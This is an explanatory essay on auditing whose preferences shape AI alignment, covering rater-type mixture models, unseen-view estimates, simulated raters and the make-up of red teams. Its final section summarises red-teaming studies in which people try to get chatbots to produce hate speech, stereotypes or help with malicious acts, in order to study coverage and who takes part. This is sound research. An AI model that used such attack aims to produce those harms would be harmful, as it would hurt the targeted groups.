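A mixture model keeps track of which choices came from the same person. It assumes that raters belong to a small number of types, each with its own preferences, and estimates both the preferences and the membership. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do this by training one language model per type and alternating between two steps:

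1. For each rater, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, based on how well that type's model predicts all the rater's choices.
2. Retrain each type's model on everyone's choices, counting each rater's choices in proportion to the probability that the rater belongs to the type.

The first step depends heavily on how many choices each person makes. Suppose 70% of raters belong to a majority type and 30% to a minority type, and a dog handler makes choices that each have a probability of 0.8 under the minority's model and 0.4 under the majority's. After one choice, the probability that the handler belongs to the minority is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 46%. After five such choices, it is 93%.

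Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 survey questions with the probabilities found in their country's polls. The method had no access to the raters' countries. The researchers then chose the resulting model that best suited each country. These models were more accurate than a single model trained on everyone for Britain, the smallest group (71.0% versus 68.1%), and for Pakistan (by about one point), but less accurate for Indonesia (by about two points) and Mexico (by about one). They also favoured each country's preferred answers by a wider margin, so sorting raters helped, but not consistently.

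Someone also has to decide how many types there are. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) compares two approaches on film preferences. A model with a fixed number of types left the right number unclear, while one that estimated the number from the data clearly found two. Yet the two models predicted withheld preferences almost equally well, with an average probability of 0.68 for the correct order. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the number of types is right.

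The types may also have little to do with values. *PEBS* (2026) points out that raters use rating scales differently, and that pooling their ratings fits an average rater who matches no individual. A mixture model applied to numerical scores could separate generous scorers from harsh ones even if both groups rank the answers in the same order. Other types might consist of careless raters.

Sorting people into groups can even create new absences. *L2CU* (2026), which groups people by how they label images, excludes anyone who gave fewer than a set number of labels in a category, because they have too few to compare. The same rule in a preference dataset would remove people who could only spare an hour, before anyone looked for their views.

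### Three explanations for the same votes

Suppose 70% of raters choose answer A over answer B. There might be two groups, with 70% of people always choosing A and 30% always choosing B, or there might be no groups, with everyone choosing A 70% of the time. If each person answers only once, the votes are the same in both cases, and no analysis of them can show which case is true.

Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish fixed camps from a crowd without camps. Members of fixed camps always repeat their answers. In the crowd without camps, each person chooses A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 each time, so the chance of giving the same answer twice is 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If ten people all repeat their answers, a crowd without camps is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only 0.4% of the time.

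People in real camps are less consistent. If three quarters of people lean towards A and a quarter towards B, and everyone follows their leaning 90% of the time, A still gets 70% of the votes, but people give the same answer twice only 82% of the time. Distinguishing 82% from 58% with reasonable confidence takes about 30 people who each answer twice.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out what each kind of answer can establish. They assume no particular formula for how people choose. Anonymous choices between two answers reveal the average preference and nothing else about the disagreement. Repeated answers reveal how much of it lasts, through a simple subtraction:

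lasting disagreement = how often two different people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves

With fixed camps this is 42% − 0%, and with the crowd it is 42% − 42%.

They also consider raters who have no preference but must choose anyway. If 40% of raters prefer A and the other 60% are indifferent and pick at random, A gets 70% of the votes (40% plus half of 60%) and B gets 30%, although nobody prefers it. Only asking the same raters again would be misleading, because the repeated answers would show some lasting disagreement, which an auditor could mistake for a group that supports B. A "no preference" button distinguishes indifferent raters from those who prefer B.

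| Explanation | Votes for A | People who repeat their answer | People who would press "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed camps | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 0% |
| 40% prefer A, the rest are indifferent | 70% | 70% | 60% |

The third row assumes that indifferent people choose each answer equally often. If they tend to click the first answer, and nobody knows how often, then even the average preference can't be determined from the votes. A single button also combines people who find the answers equally good with people who reject both. With separate buttons, the dog handler offered a flat refusal or a list of punishments could report that neither is acceptable.

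Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions with identical patterns of votes but different causes of disagreement. A rule that used only the votes identified the cause no better than chance. Adding either repeated questions or a "no preference" option let the rule identify some causes, and adding both let it identify all of them reliably. They generated the data from their own assumptions, so the simulation tests the mathematics and not how real raters behave. They assumed, for example, that a person's two answers to the same question are independent. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it for consistency, which would make a crowd look like camps, so repeated questions need other items between them.

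Saravanan and colleagues note that people may differ permanently because they hold different values or because they read the instructions differently. Even a perfect measurement of lasting disagreement wouldn't show which is the cause, but asking raters for their reasons is one way to find out.

### Choices among three answers

Chidambaram and colleagues found that one choice per person can be enough to reveal hidden types if each person chooses among three answers instead of two. The earlier message about procrastination shows why. Suppose half of raters are strict and half relaxed, with w of 2 and −2, and the answers push the user fully (v = 1), moderately (v = 0.5) or not at all (v = 0). Every pair splits 50/50, as it would if all raters were indifferent. With all three answers available, indifferent raters would pick each one a third of the time, but the strict and relaxed raters together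 pick the moderate answer only 24% of the time and each extreme 38%, which reveals the division.

This appears to contradict Saravanan and colleagues, who need repeats to detect lasting differences, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues assume an extended Bradley-Terry formula, in which each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features. Under that formula, a shortage of moderate choices can only mean that people differ. They also assume that a person's type is unrelated to the prompts and answers they see. That is plausible when a developer assigns prompts at random, but not when people write their own, as they do on LMArena.

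The practical gain was small. The researchers simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each person made one choice. For the opposites, choices among three answers raised accuracy from 52% and 55% to 58% for both, while models trained on a large dataset labelled with the true personalities reached 76% and 77%. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly. The theorem guarantees full recovery only with an unlimited number of people, and a real dataset may be far too small.

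An auditor rarely needs to know everything about each person's preferences. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) starts from the differences that a planner cares about and examines which sets of options would reveal them. For dog handlers, the useful question is whether they would choose a sharp tug on the lead or a blow. The auditor does not need to know how they rank treats and toys.

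### How many repeats it takes to measure strength

Repeats might also recover what the Borda count loses. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) studied how many times each person must make the same comparison before a developer can rank models by average benefit. They found that this number grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest gap between two models' averages. Halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats per person, whereas a simpler method would need roughly four times as many. Existing data still falls well short. An early LMArena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per person across all their prompts.

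The result relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats consistency as a sign of how strong a preference is. A person who chooses A nine times in ten counts as caring more than one who chooses it six times in ten. But people can be perfectly consistent about trivial things. Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility proof covers people whose choices never waver, and repeating a question to them doesn't show how strongly they feel. A student who needs the Pell Grant and one who finds information about it mildly tedious might both be perfectly consistent. Asking how much the information matters to them would be more direct, though people may exaggerate if they know that strong feelings count for more.

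The easiest improvement is to keep an anonymous code for each rater, so that judgments by the same person can be linked. Shirali and colleagues proved that without these links, standard estimation methods cannot measure how much types of people differ on a pair of answers, and that linking judgments in pairs is enough to estimate it. A code reveals less about a rater than a demographic profile does, although a long record of choices could still help identify someone.

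### People outside the data

Finding a camp this way reveals its share of the rater pool, but not its share of the public. A camp that includes 30% of raters could include 5% or 60% of the public, and without demographic data an auditor can't reweight the raters to correct for this. The auditor can instead ask a representative sample of the public a few questions that separate the camps well.

Clustering can find only groups that have members in the rater pool. It sorts the people who took part into types, as it does in online consultations, no matter who is missing. If the platform never recruited a dog handler, the model would still assign every rater to a type and predict their choices just as well, and its output would give an auditor no reason to suspect that another type exists.

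## Estimating the views of people who were not asked

An auditor who wants to know the views of people outside the rater pool has to extrapolate from the people inside it. Ecologists extrapolate in a similar way to estimate how many species their traps have missed, and an auditor could apply their formulas to opinions. The auditor could also ask a language model how members of a missing group would have judged an item.

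### The chance that the next comment is new

Suppose a developer asks 400 people how an assistant should answer questions about disciplining a pet. Each person writes one comment, and staff sort the comments into 90 themes, 30 of which come up only once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next comment raises a new theme = themes raised once / all comments

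Here the estimated chance that the next comment raises a new theme is 30/400, or 7.5%. This works because any of the 400 comments can be treated as the last to arrive. Its theme would be new only if none of the other 399 people had raised it, which is true of 30 comments. The chance is almost the same for the 401st comment.

The estimate depends entirely on rare items, so it is unstable in small samples. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give the example of a language model that answers the same question 15 times. It gives six different answers, three of them only once. The formula gives 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% that they set as the true value. With one more or one fewer answer that appeared only once, it would have given 27% or 13%. They propose moving such unstable estimates towards 50%, which helped most in small samples with many rare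 items. The problem is milder with 400 comments. If 15 of the themes came up twice, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of just under four percentage points.

The 7.5% could come from 30 missing themes that each appear in 0.25% of comments, or from 750 that each appear in 0.01%, so it does not show how many themes are missing. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes how much anyone could ever discover from how much a given amount of further sampling will discover. Predicting the results of further sampling is easier than estimating the total, which requires an assumption about how rare the rarest theme can be. An auditor therefore cannot use these statistics alone to show that a consultation has found every view.

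### How far predictions can reach

Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story behind the standard method. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. A formula that Good and Toulmin later developed gives 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + ..., which comes to 75. If t is the size of the new sample divided by the size of the old one, the general version is

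expected new themes = t × (themes raised once) − t² × (themes raised twice) + t³ × (themes raised three times) − ...

Suppose 15 of the developer's 90 themes came up twice, ten three times and eight four times. For 100 more comments, t is 0.25, and the formula gives 7.5 − 0.94 + 0.16 − 0.03, or about 6.7 new themes. The answer is a little below 7.5 because some of the new comments will repeat one another.

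The formula works well until the new sample is as large as the old one, but breaks down beyond that. For 800 more comments, t is 2, and a single theme raised 12 times would change the prediction by 2¹², or 4,096 themes. Orlitsky and colleagues solved this by giving the later terms less weight. They proved that their method can predict samples several times larger than the original, and that no method can do much better in general. The maximum multiple grows with the logarithm of the original sample size, so increasing the original sample from 400 comments to 40,000 would less than double it.

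Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the rare themes. If their frequencies follow a power law, with a few common themes and a very long tail of rare ones, Eriksson recommends

expected new themes = themes seen × ((1 + t)^a − 1)

where a is the share of themes raised only once, here 30/90. For 3,600 more comments, this gives about 104 new themes, more than the first 400 comments produced. The prediction is only as good as the assumption of a power law, which 90 themes are too few to test well.

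Comments often raise several themes at once. Eriksson shows that the Good-Toulmin formula still works if people are independent of one another and each can raise only a limited number of themes. But Eriksson's margins of error apply only when each observation contains a single item.

### Why the estimate stops at the recruitment method

All these formulas assume that new observations come from the same source as the old ones. Corbet's table could predict the catch from another trip to Malaya, but not from a trip to Peru. If the 400 people came from an online labelling platform, the 7.5% applies to the next worker on that platform. Shepherds outside the sampling frame and people who never volunteer have no effect on the number of themes raised once, so the estimate would be 7.5% whether they had no distinct views or hundreds of them.

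Eriksson describes an extreme case in which every animal lives in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. If an expedition misses the cave, nobody can use its results to predict what the next one will find. A herding club could be like that cave, because inviting its members might add dozens of new themes at once.

An auditor can still use the estimate to test a recruitment method. Suppose the developer collects 50 more comments through farming associations instead of the platform. If the new commenters resembled the earlier ones, about four of the 50 comments would raise a theme missing from the first 400. If 15 do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the platform probably missed people with different concerns. *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) extends the formulas to several populations, but it needs a sample from each.

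The answer also depends on how finely staff divide the comments into themes.

| How staff code the 400 comments | Themes | Themes raised once | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad themes | 25 | 4 | 1% |
| The original themes | 90 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Narrow themes | 180 | 100 | 25% |
| Every comment as its own theme | 400 | 400 | 100% |

None of these is the correct coding, but a developer who wants to look thorough could choose broad themes. Broad themes can also hide the view an auditor is looking for. If staff file a dog handler's comment about a sharp tug on the lead under "physical discipline", along with comments about hitting, the handler's distinction between the two is lost and the theme looks well covered. A developer should therefore fix the coding rules before counting, have two people code the comments separately, and publish the estimate from each person's coding.

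Interview researchers have a related idea called saturation. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* describes it as the point when new data produce little or no new information, and traces it to a 1967 book by sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss. Formal statistics are less common in this work. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022) found 23 articles that tested when saturation occurs, six of which used statistical modelling. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* examined 28 cases in which people listed items such as illnesses or holidays. Each additional person tended to add fewer new items, and in 21 of the 28 cases the number of people already interviewed significantly predicted how many new items were added.

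Applying the Good-Turing estimate to AI values is still mainly a proposal. Trying it would require little new data, because some preference datasets already contain raters' written reasons for their choices, and public consultations already collect comments. A developer could use it to tell that they had stopped collecting views too early, but not to identify who was missing or what those people think.

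### Language models in place of people

A language model can produce an opinion for any group a developer names, including one that no recruiter has reached. That opinion may or may not resemble what members of the group would have said.

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from mid-2023 with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also told each model to speak from the perspective of each group, and collected 100 answers per question.

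They found two problems. One was misportrayal, in which a model's answers resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers. When models were asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in American society, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models on six measures of similarity). The same was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration in the role of someone with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

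Wang and colleagues attribute this to the text that models learn from. Online text rarely identifies its author, and when it does mention an identity, the author may well be someone who doesn't share it. Using names typical of a group instead of identity labels brought the models' answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, with some exceptions.

The other problem was flattening, meaning that the models' answers varied less than people's in nearly every comparison. The researchers sorted answers into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its writing incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

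However, Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal in the two tasks closest to rating: judging whether a message was toxic and rewriting a text more positively. They concluded that models might be acceptable for some labelling that would otherwise cost too much. This gives an auditor limited reassurance, because identity made little difference to people's answers on those tasks. The tasks therefore could not show whether a model captures differences between groups where they exist.

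### Predicting a group's average

Models may do better at estimating what share of a group would object to something, because this does not require imitating individuals. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 members of a group had reported whether they personally found it toxic. Other people and a range of language models then estimated what percentage of the group would find it toxic, without seeing those answers.

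For women, men and non-binary people, a single GPT model estimate of the group's views was more accurate than one person's, even when that person belonged to the group. It was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' votes.

A model can estimate a group's views more accurately than a small sample of its members. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, one member's vote gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, which is wrong by 60 or 40 points. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 49 points. Averaging five votes reduces it to 22 points, so a model that is typically wrong by 22 points does as well as five people. Such a model could be useful because many datasets have five or fewer raters per item, but matching five people is a low standard, since fifty votes would reduce the typical error to 7 points.

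Amin and colleagues use a general formula for the average of k estimates:

expected squared error = bias² + r × V + (1 − r) × V / k

V measures how much the individual estimates vary, and r is the correlation between their errors. Adding estimates reduces only the last term. People's guesses vary widely, so the first few additions help a lot. Asking a model again barely helps because it gives nearly the same answer each time, and any bias remains. The bias differed widely between models and could also change with the wording of the prompt.

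Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made its estimates worse. One comment declared that men are trash, and 89% of non-binary people found it toxic. A Qwen model reasoned that the comment did not target non-binary people and estimated 42%. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning often led models to decide whether a comment met a definition of toxicity, instead of predicting how many people would object.

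### Testing whether a model can tell groups apart

A model can score well at estimating a group's views without using any information about the group. Suppose dog handlers agree with the public on 95 of 100 questions about dog training. A model that assumes the handlers share the public's views will be right on those 95 questions and wrong on the five that matter to an auditor.

Amin and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could predict the gap between groups:

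gap = share of one group that finds a comment toxic − share of the other group that does

They correlated the predicted gaps with the real ones across all the comments. A model that ignores the group always predicts a gap of zero, so it fails the test even if its estimates are otherwise accurate.

For women and men, people estimating their own group's views achieved a correlation of 0.27. The best model, GPT-5.1, reached 0.34, but the difference could easily be chance. For men and non-binary people, the human estimates reached 0.31, while three models scored significantly lower, at 0.05 to 0.08. One of the three was GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, though with low to moderate effort it matched the human estimates. For women and non-binary people, neither people nor models did clearly better than chance, because the two groups agreed on almost everything.

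Even the best of these correlations are weak, partly because the real gaps are themselves estimates. With 50 people in each group, a measured gap on a divisive comment can easily be ten points off, so no method could have reached a correlation near 1.

The researchers also had models estimate safety ratings for the groups in DICES-350. All 16 models made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. Errors were also generally larger for less common groups. But for many models, the error did not increase when Generation Z was narrowed to men and then to men with no more than a high school education, possibly because those men write a lot of the text that models learn from. Some of the increase for college-educated groups may also come from the human data. A narrow group in DICES-350 may have only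 a handful of raters, which makes its measured average unreliable, so an accurate model could appear to be wrong.

### Spending human ratings where the model fails

If a model represents some groups better than others, a developer could let it handle the easy groups and pay people from the difficult ones. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, designed a method for this:

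1. A language model rates every item.
2. People chosen at random rate some of the items.
3. A second, simpler model learns to predict the language model's error from the traits of the human rater.
4. The researchers collect further ratings in batches, mostly from people for whom the predicted error is large, and update the predictions after each batch.
5. They use the human ratings to correct the language model's average for each group, and give less weight to people whom the method was more likely to select.

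For example, if the model predicts that people over 50 would give a set of comments an average offensiveness rating of 2.4, but they actually rate those comments 0.9 lower on average, the corrected figure is 1.5.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with 200 human ratings per trial. The table shows the average error in percentage points for GPT-5.2 alone and for the two ways of adding human ratings.

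| Method | Politeness, over 50 | Politeness, average of age groups | Offensiveness, over 50 | Offensiveness, average of age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 playing a member of the group | 12.9 | 7.0 | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 shown a few examples | 16.3 | 7.5 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Corrected with people chosen at random | 13.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Corrected with people chosen by predicted error | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

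Human ratings made a large difference for offensiveness, regardless of how the researchers chose the raters. Targeting made a much smaller difference. It slightly reduced the error for people over 50, the group that GPT-5.2 represented worst, but increased the average error across age groups. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore present targeting as a way to help particular groups, not as a better method overall.

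Targeting does not always help small groups, because it selects people by the model's predicted error rather than by how few people from their group have taken part. For offensiveness, it raised the average number of ratings from people over 50 from 21.6 to 25.8, but reduced the number from Black raters from 9.0 to 6.8. It can also direct ratings to a group whose members disagree with one another, since no single prediction can fit them all. A developer who wants to protect a particular minority should therefore set a minimum number of ratings from its members.

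GPT-5.2's poor results for offensiveness do not necessarily contradict Amin and colleagues' findings, because the tasks differed. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of a group would object, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues asked for a rating, sometimes while the model played a member of the group. The comments and human raters also differed. A developer who has checked a model on one task should check it again before using it on another.

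### No check without members of the group

Both studies depend on judgments from members of the groups concerned. Amin and colleagues needed them to calculate the true averages and gaps, and Mehrotra and colleagues needed them to measure and correct the model's errors. If no dog handler has rated anything, a model will still estimate what share of handlers would accept a sharp tug on the lead. The estimate might be accurate, but nobody could check it, and a more capable model would not change that.

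A developer could check the model on a similar group, such as people who train horses, but this assumes that the two groups think alike. Merging groups before weighting requires the same assumption. Good results for large groups are weak evidence, since models tended to do worse on uncommon ones. Some people have left almost nothing for a model to learn from. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and that some cultures rely on speech more than writing.

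A developer could check the model's predictions by asking a few members of the group. Suppose 50 handlers each rate the same 20 answers about dogs, chosen at random from 10,000. If the model accurately predicts the handlers' average ratings and how these differ from other raters', the developer has some reason to trust it on the other 9,980 answers. The model would then save much of the rating work, but the developer would still have to find the 50 handlers.

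### What disappears along with the raters

Replacing human raters with models could have a drawback even if the models were accurate. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 79% did not define or describe values, and 91% did not identify the people whose values a model should follow. Some of the papers replaced human raters with models on the grounds that people were unreliable, expensive or slow. Smart and colleagues call this trend "alignment without humans" and warn that it could close off ways of contesting the values in a model.

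The percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed about how to classify a paper. Some figures also conflict. The reviewers report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, but also that 77% of the papers that used human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the 94 reviewed. The concern about contesting values is an argument and not something they measured.

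There is still a serious argument against simulating raters instead of asking them. A dog handler choosing between a flat refusal and a list of punishments can complain that both are wrong, question the instructions or refuse to continue. A simulated handler can also write an objection, but a developer who dislikes it can change the prompt until it disappears, and no real person will notice. Coyne's account of raters as a small legislature raises a more basic problem, because predicting how people would vote does not let them take part in the decision.

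How much a developer would lose by replacing raters with model estimates depends on what the raters could do before. If they could only choose between two answers, and a filter or majority vote then removed their dissent, they had little chance to contest anything. Amin and colleagues recommend using models to estimate averages and saving people's time for work that needs context or participation. They also accept that when the stakes are high, the right of affected people to decide for themselves may matter more than statistical accuracy.

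## Who takes part in red teaming

Members of a red team decide what to look for, while raters, real or simulated, judge what someone shows them. A developer whose rater pool lacks dog handlers can ask handlers later to judge the existing answers about dogs. But if nobody on the red team thinks to ask about training dogs, there are no answers to judge, and an audit of the ratings won't reveal the gap. The list of red team members therefore needs its own audit.

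### Counting attacks as well as people

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from the company's models. The instructions left the choice of subject largely to the workers. At each turn a worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the researchers trained a reward model on many of these choices. Any subject that no worker raised was therefore missing from both the test and this training data.

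Only 115 of the 324 workers answered a demographic survey, so the demographics of the other 209 are unknown. Of those who answered, 94 were White, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None was under 25, and two were 65 or older.

About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each, compared with 28 each for the other workers. All 50 could have skipped the survey, in which case the published demographics would include none of them. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not examine whether different groups looked for different harms or were better at finding them.

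As with raters, an auditor should count contributions as well as people. Suppose six of the 324 workers belonged to a religious minority. Even if membership had no effect on how much people worked, there would be a 36% chance that none of the six were among the 50 most active. In that case, they would make up 1.9% of the workers but supply only about 0.4% of the attacks. All 324 workers together are equivalent to at most about 77 equally active people, according to Kish's formula for effective sample size applied to attacks per person.

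The number of attacks a person made can also overstate how much they contributed. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, and some of them saved time by repeating one request with a few words changed. Counting the different subjects each person raised would correct for this.

Some kinds of attack were rare or missing from the results. Reviewers sorted 1,000 of the attacks by topic and found that discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics and animal abuse among the least. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models were trained partly on code. They suggest that there might have been some if more workers had expertise in the field. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff also found successful types of attack that were absent from the crowdworkers' data.

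### Assigning what to look for

A developer can tell red teamers what to test, so that less depends on what they happen to think of. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*, with 225 red teamers who held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. For each conversation, a program wrote instructions that combined a randomly chosen safety rule to test, how hard to push, and a type of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also named one of 15 groups to target: four races, three genders, and eight combinations of race with male or female. Red teamers still chose the topic of conversation.

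The researchers then sorted samples from four sources into 20 clusters by meaning. The sources were their own data, Anthropic's attacks, a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The table shows the share of each sample that fell into each of six clusters.

| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
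|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, mostly about women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

Assigning subjects clearly moved the red team's attention to those the researchers had chosen, but it did not make the team cover everything. Two subjects that made up over 40% of what users flagged were almost absent from all three red-team exercises. This comparison is rough, because the models differed and users may have flagged replies that were merely useless. Even so, it shows how assigning subjects from a list can replace the red teamers' blind spots with those of whoever wrote the list.

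Within the chosen subjects, the attacks were spread fairly evenly across groups, except that there were fewer on non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. Weidinger and colleagues wanted members of each group to judge the attacks on it, but could not recruit enough people from these three. Of the 313 people who took part as red teamers or judges, 1.9% said they were non-binary, 1.3% were Muslim and 1.0% were 65 or older. All lived in the United States, and all the attacks were in English.

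The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but testing combinations of traits revealed differences. For example, it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about White men.

### What changes when members of the group take part

The STAR researchers normally had two members of a group rate each conversation about that group. To see whether this mattered, they also had outsiders rate some of the conversations. Members of the targeted group found a broken rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, Weidinger and colleagues report 30% in their main text, but their tables give 38% or 39%, and the separate results for the two rules imply about 40%, so the smaller gap is safer to use. The gap came mainly from hate speech (50% for members and about 40% for outsiders), while the difference for stereotypes was small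 enough to be due to chance.

The raters' reasons were more informative than the totals. Members of a group more often objected to indirect references to it and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more willing to excuse a reply that included a disclaimer.

Whether attackers belonged to the group they targeted made no clear difference to their success. Half of the attacks on each group came from its members and half from outsiders. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a gap that could easily be chance. However, all the attackers had been told which group and which rule to test. The result suggests that outsiders can test a known harm about as well as members can, but it doesn't show whether outsiders would have thought of the same harms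 without instructions, which anyone auditing a red team's roster needs to know.

Weidinger and colleagues also had a procedure for disagreements between raters. Two raters judged whether each conversation broke the rule, choosing "definitely", "probably", "probably not" or "definitely not", and explained their choices. If their scores were at least two points apart on this four-point scale, an arbitrator, also from the relevant group, read both explanations and gave a separate score, and the researchers kept all three scores. Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of siding with one rater, and their comments showed where the rules were unclear, such as on whether a fictional story can promote a stereotype.

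The threshold for arbitration misses some important disagreements. If one rater thinks the model probably broke the rule and the other thinks it probably did not, their scores are only one point apart, so nobody arbitrates. Arbitration also can't help when both raters miss the same harm, because they agree.

### Red teaming by people whom a stereotype targets

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked members of a stigmatised group to red-team chatbots. In South Korea, many people look down on graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, and employers may rate them lower for the same performance. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities, and each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express prejudice against people like them.

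The participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. They then marked what was harmful or safe in the replies. The most common harm, marked 35 times, was a reply that assumed regional universities are inferior. They marked 27 cases in which a reply presented discrimination as a fact without criticising it, and 17 in which the model added a prejudice the participant had not mentioned. They also objected to replies that advised graduates to overcome discrimination through their own efforts, because such advice treats unfairness as something to put up with, though an outsider might well find the same advice encouraging.

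Participants believed that outsiders would have missed much of this, and one said that people who had not experienced the stereotype could not ask deeper questions. But no outsiders did the same task, so the study cannot confirm this belief. The STAR result on attackers is a reason for caution, though the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues list specific harms that members of the group recognised, which a developer could show to other raters to find out whether they see them too.

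The work also hurt the people who did it. The researchers measured changes with Cohen's d, which here is the average change divided by how much the changes varied between people. Distress rose by 1.08 and negative feelings by 1.00, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Participants also became more conscious of being stereotyped (0.71) and thought less well of their group's standing (0.47), but their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because their reactions were worrying. One participant said that the chatbot's replies felt like the whole world speaking, because its data came from society at large.

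Many participants nevertheless valued the experience. Fourteen wanted more than 45 minutes, and several saw the work as a way to protect others. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of reading prejudice against one's own group from the effect of reading offensive text in general. The researchers did not check whether the distress lasted.

A counselling psychologist helped design the safeguards, researchers trained in counselling watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time with full pay. The researchers also turned away seven applicants whose answers to a questionnaire suggested a risk of renewed trauma. This was sensible, but it may have excluded some of the people whom the stereotype had hurt most. A developer who screens volunteers this way could invite those people to help choose topics without having to provoke or read the model's replies.

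Together, the two studies give more reason to involve members of a group in choosing what to test and judging the results than to have them carry out every attack. Judging can also be distressing, but if outsiders did the repetitive work of producing harmful replies, members would need to see only a selection.

### How organisations fill the roster

Few exercises appear to choose their participants this carefully. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises, most of them by private companies, and found that the choice of team affected which risks it examined. Crowds working under time limits kept to harms that were easy to produce. Hand-picked experts examined risks in more depth, but these were the risks that they and the organisers considered most important. Language models used as red teams depended on older datasets, which covered only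 certain kinds of offence.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse red-team datasets. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside the field. People who reused a dataset generally inherited its categories of harm. One of them considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in an existing list, a check that cannot detect harms the list omits. Another interviewee's team collected social stigmas from conversations and research papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. That filter could remove a stigma that matters only elsewhere before anyone wrote a test for it.

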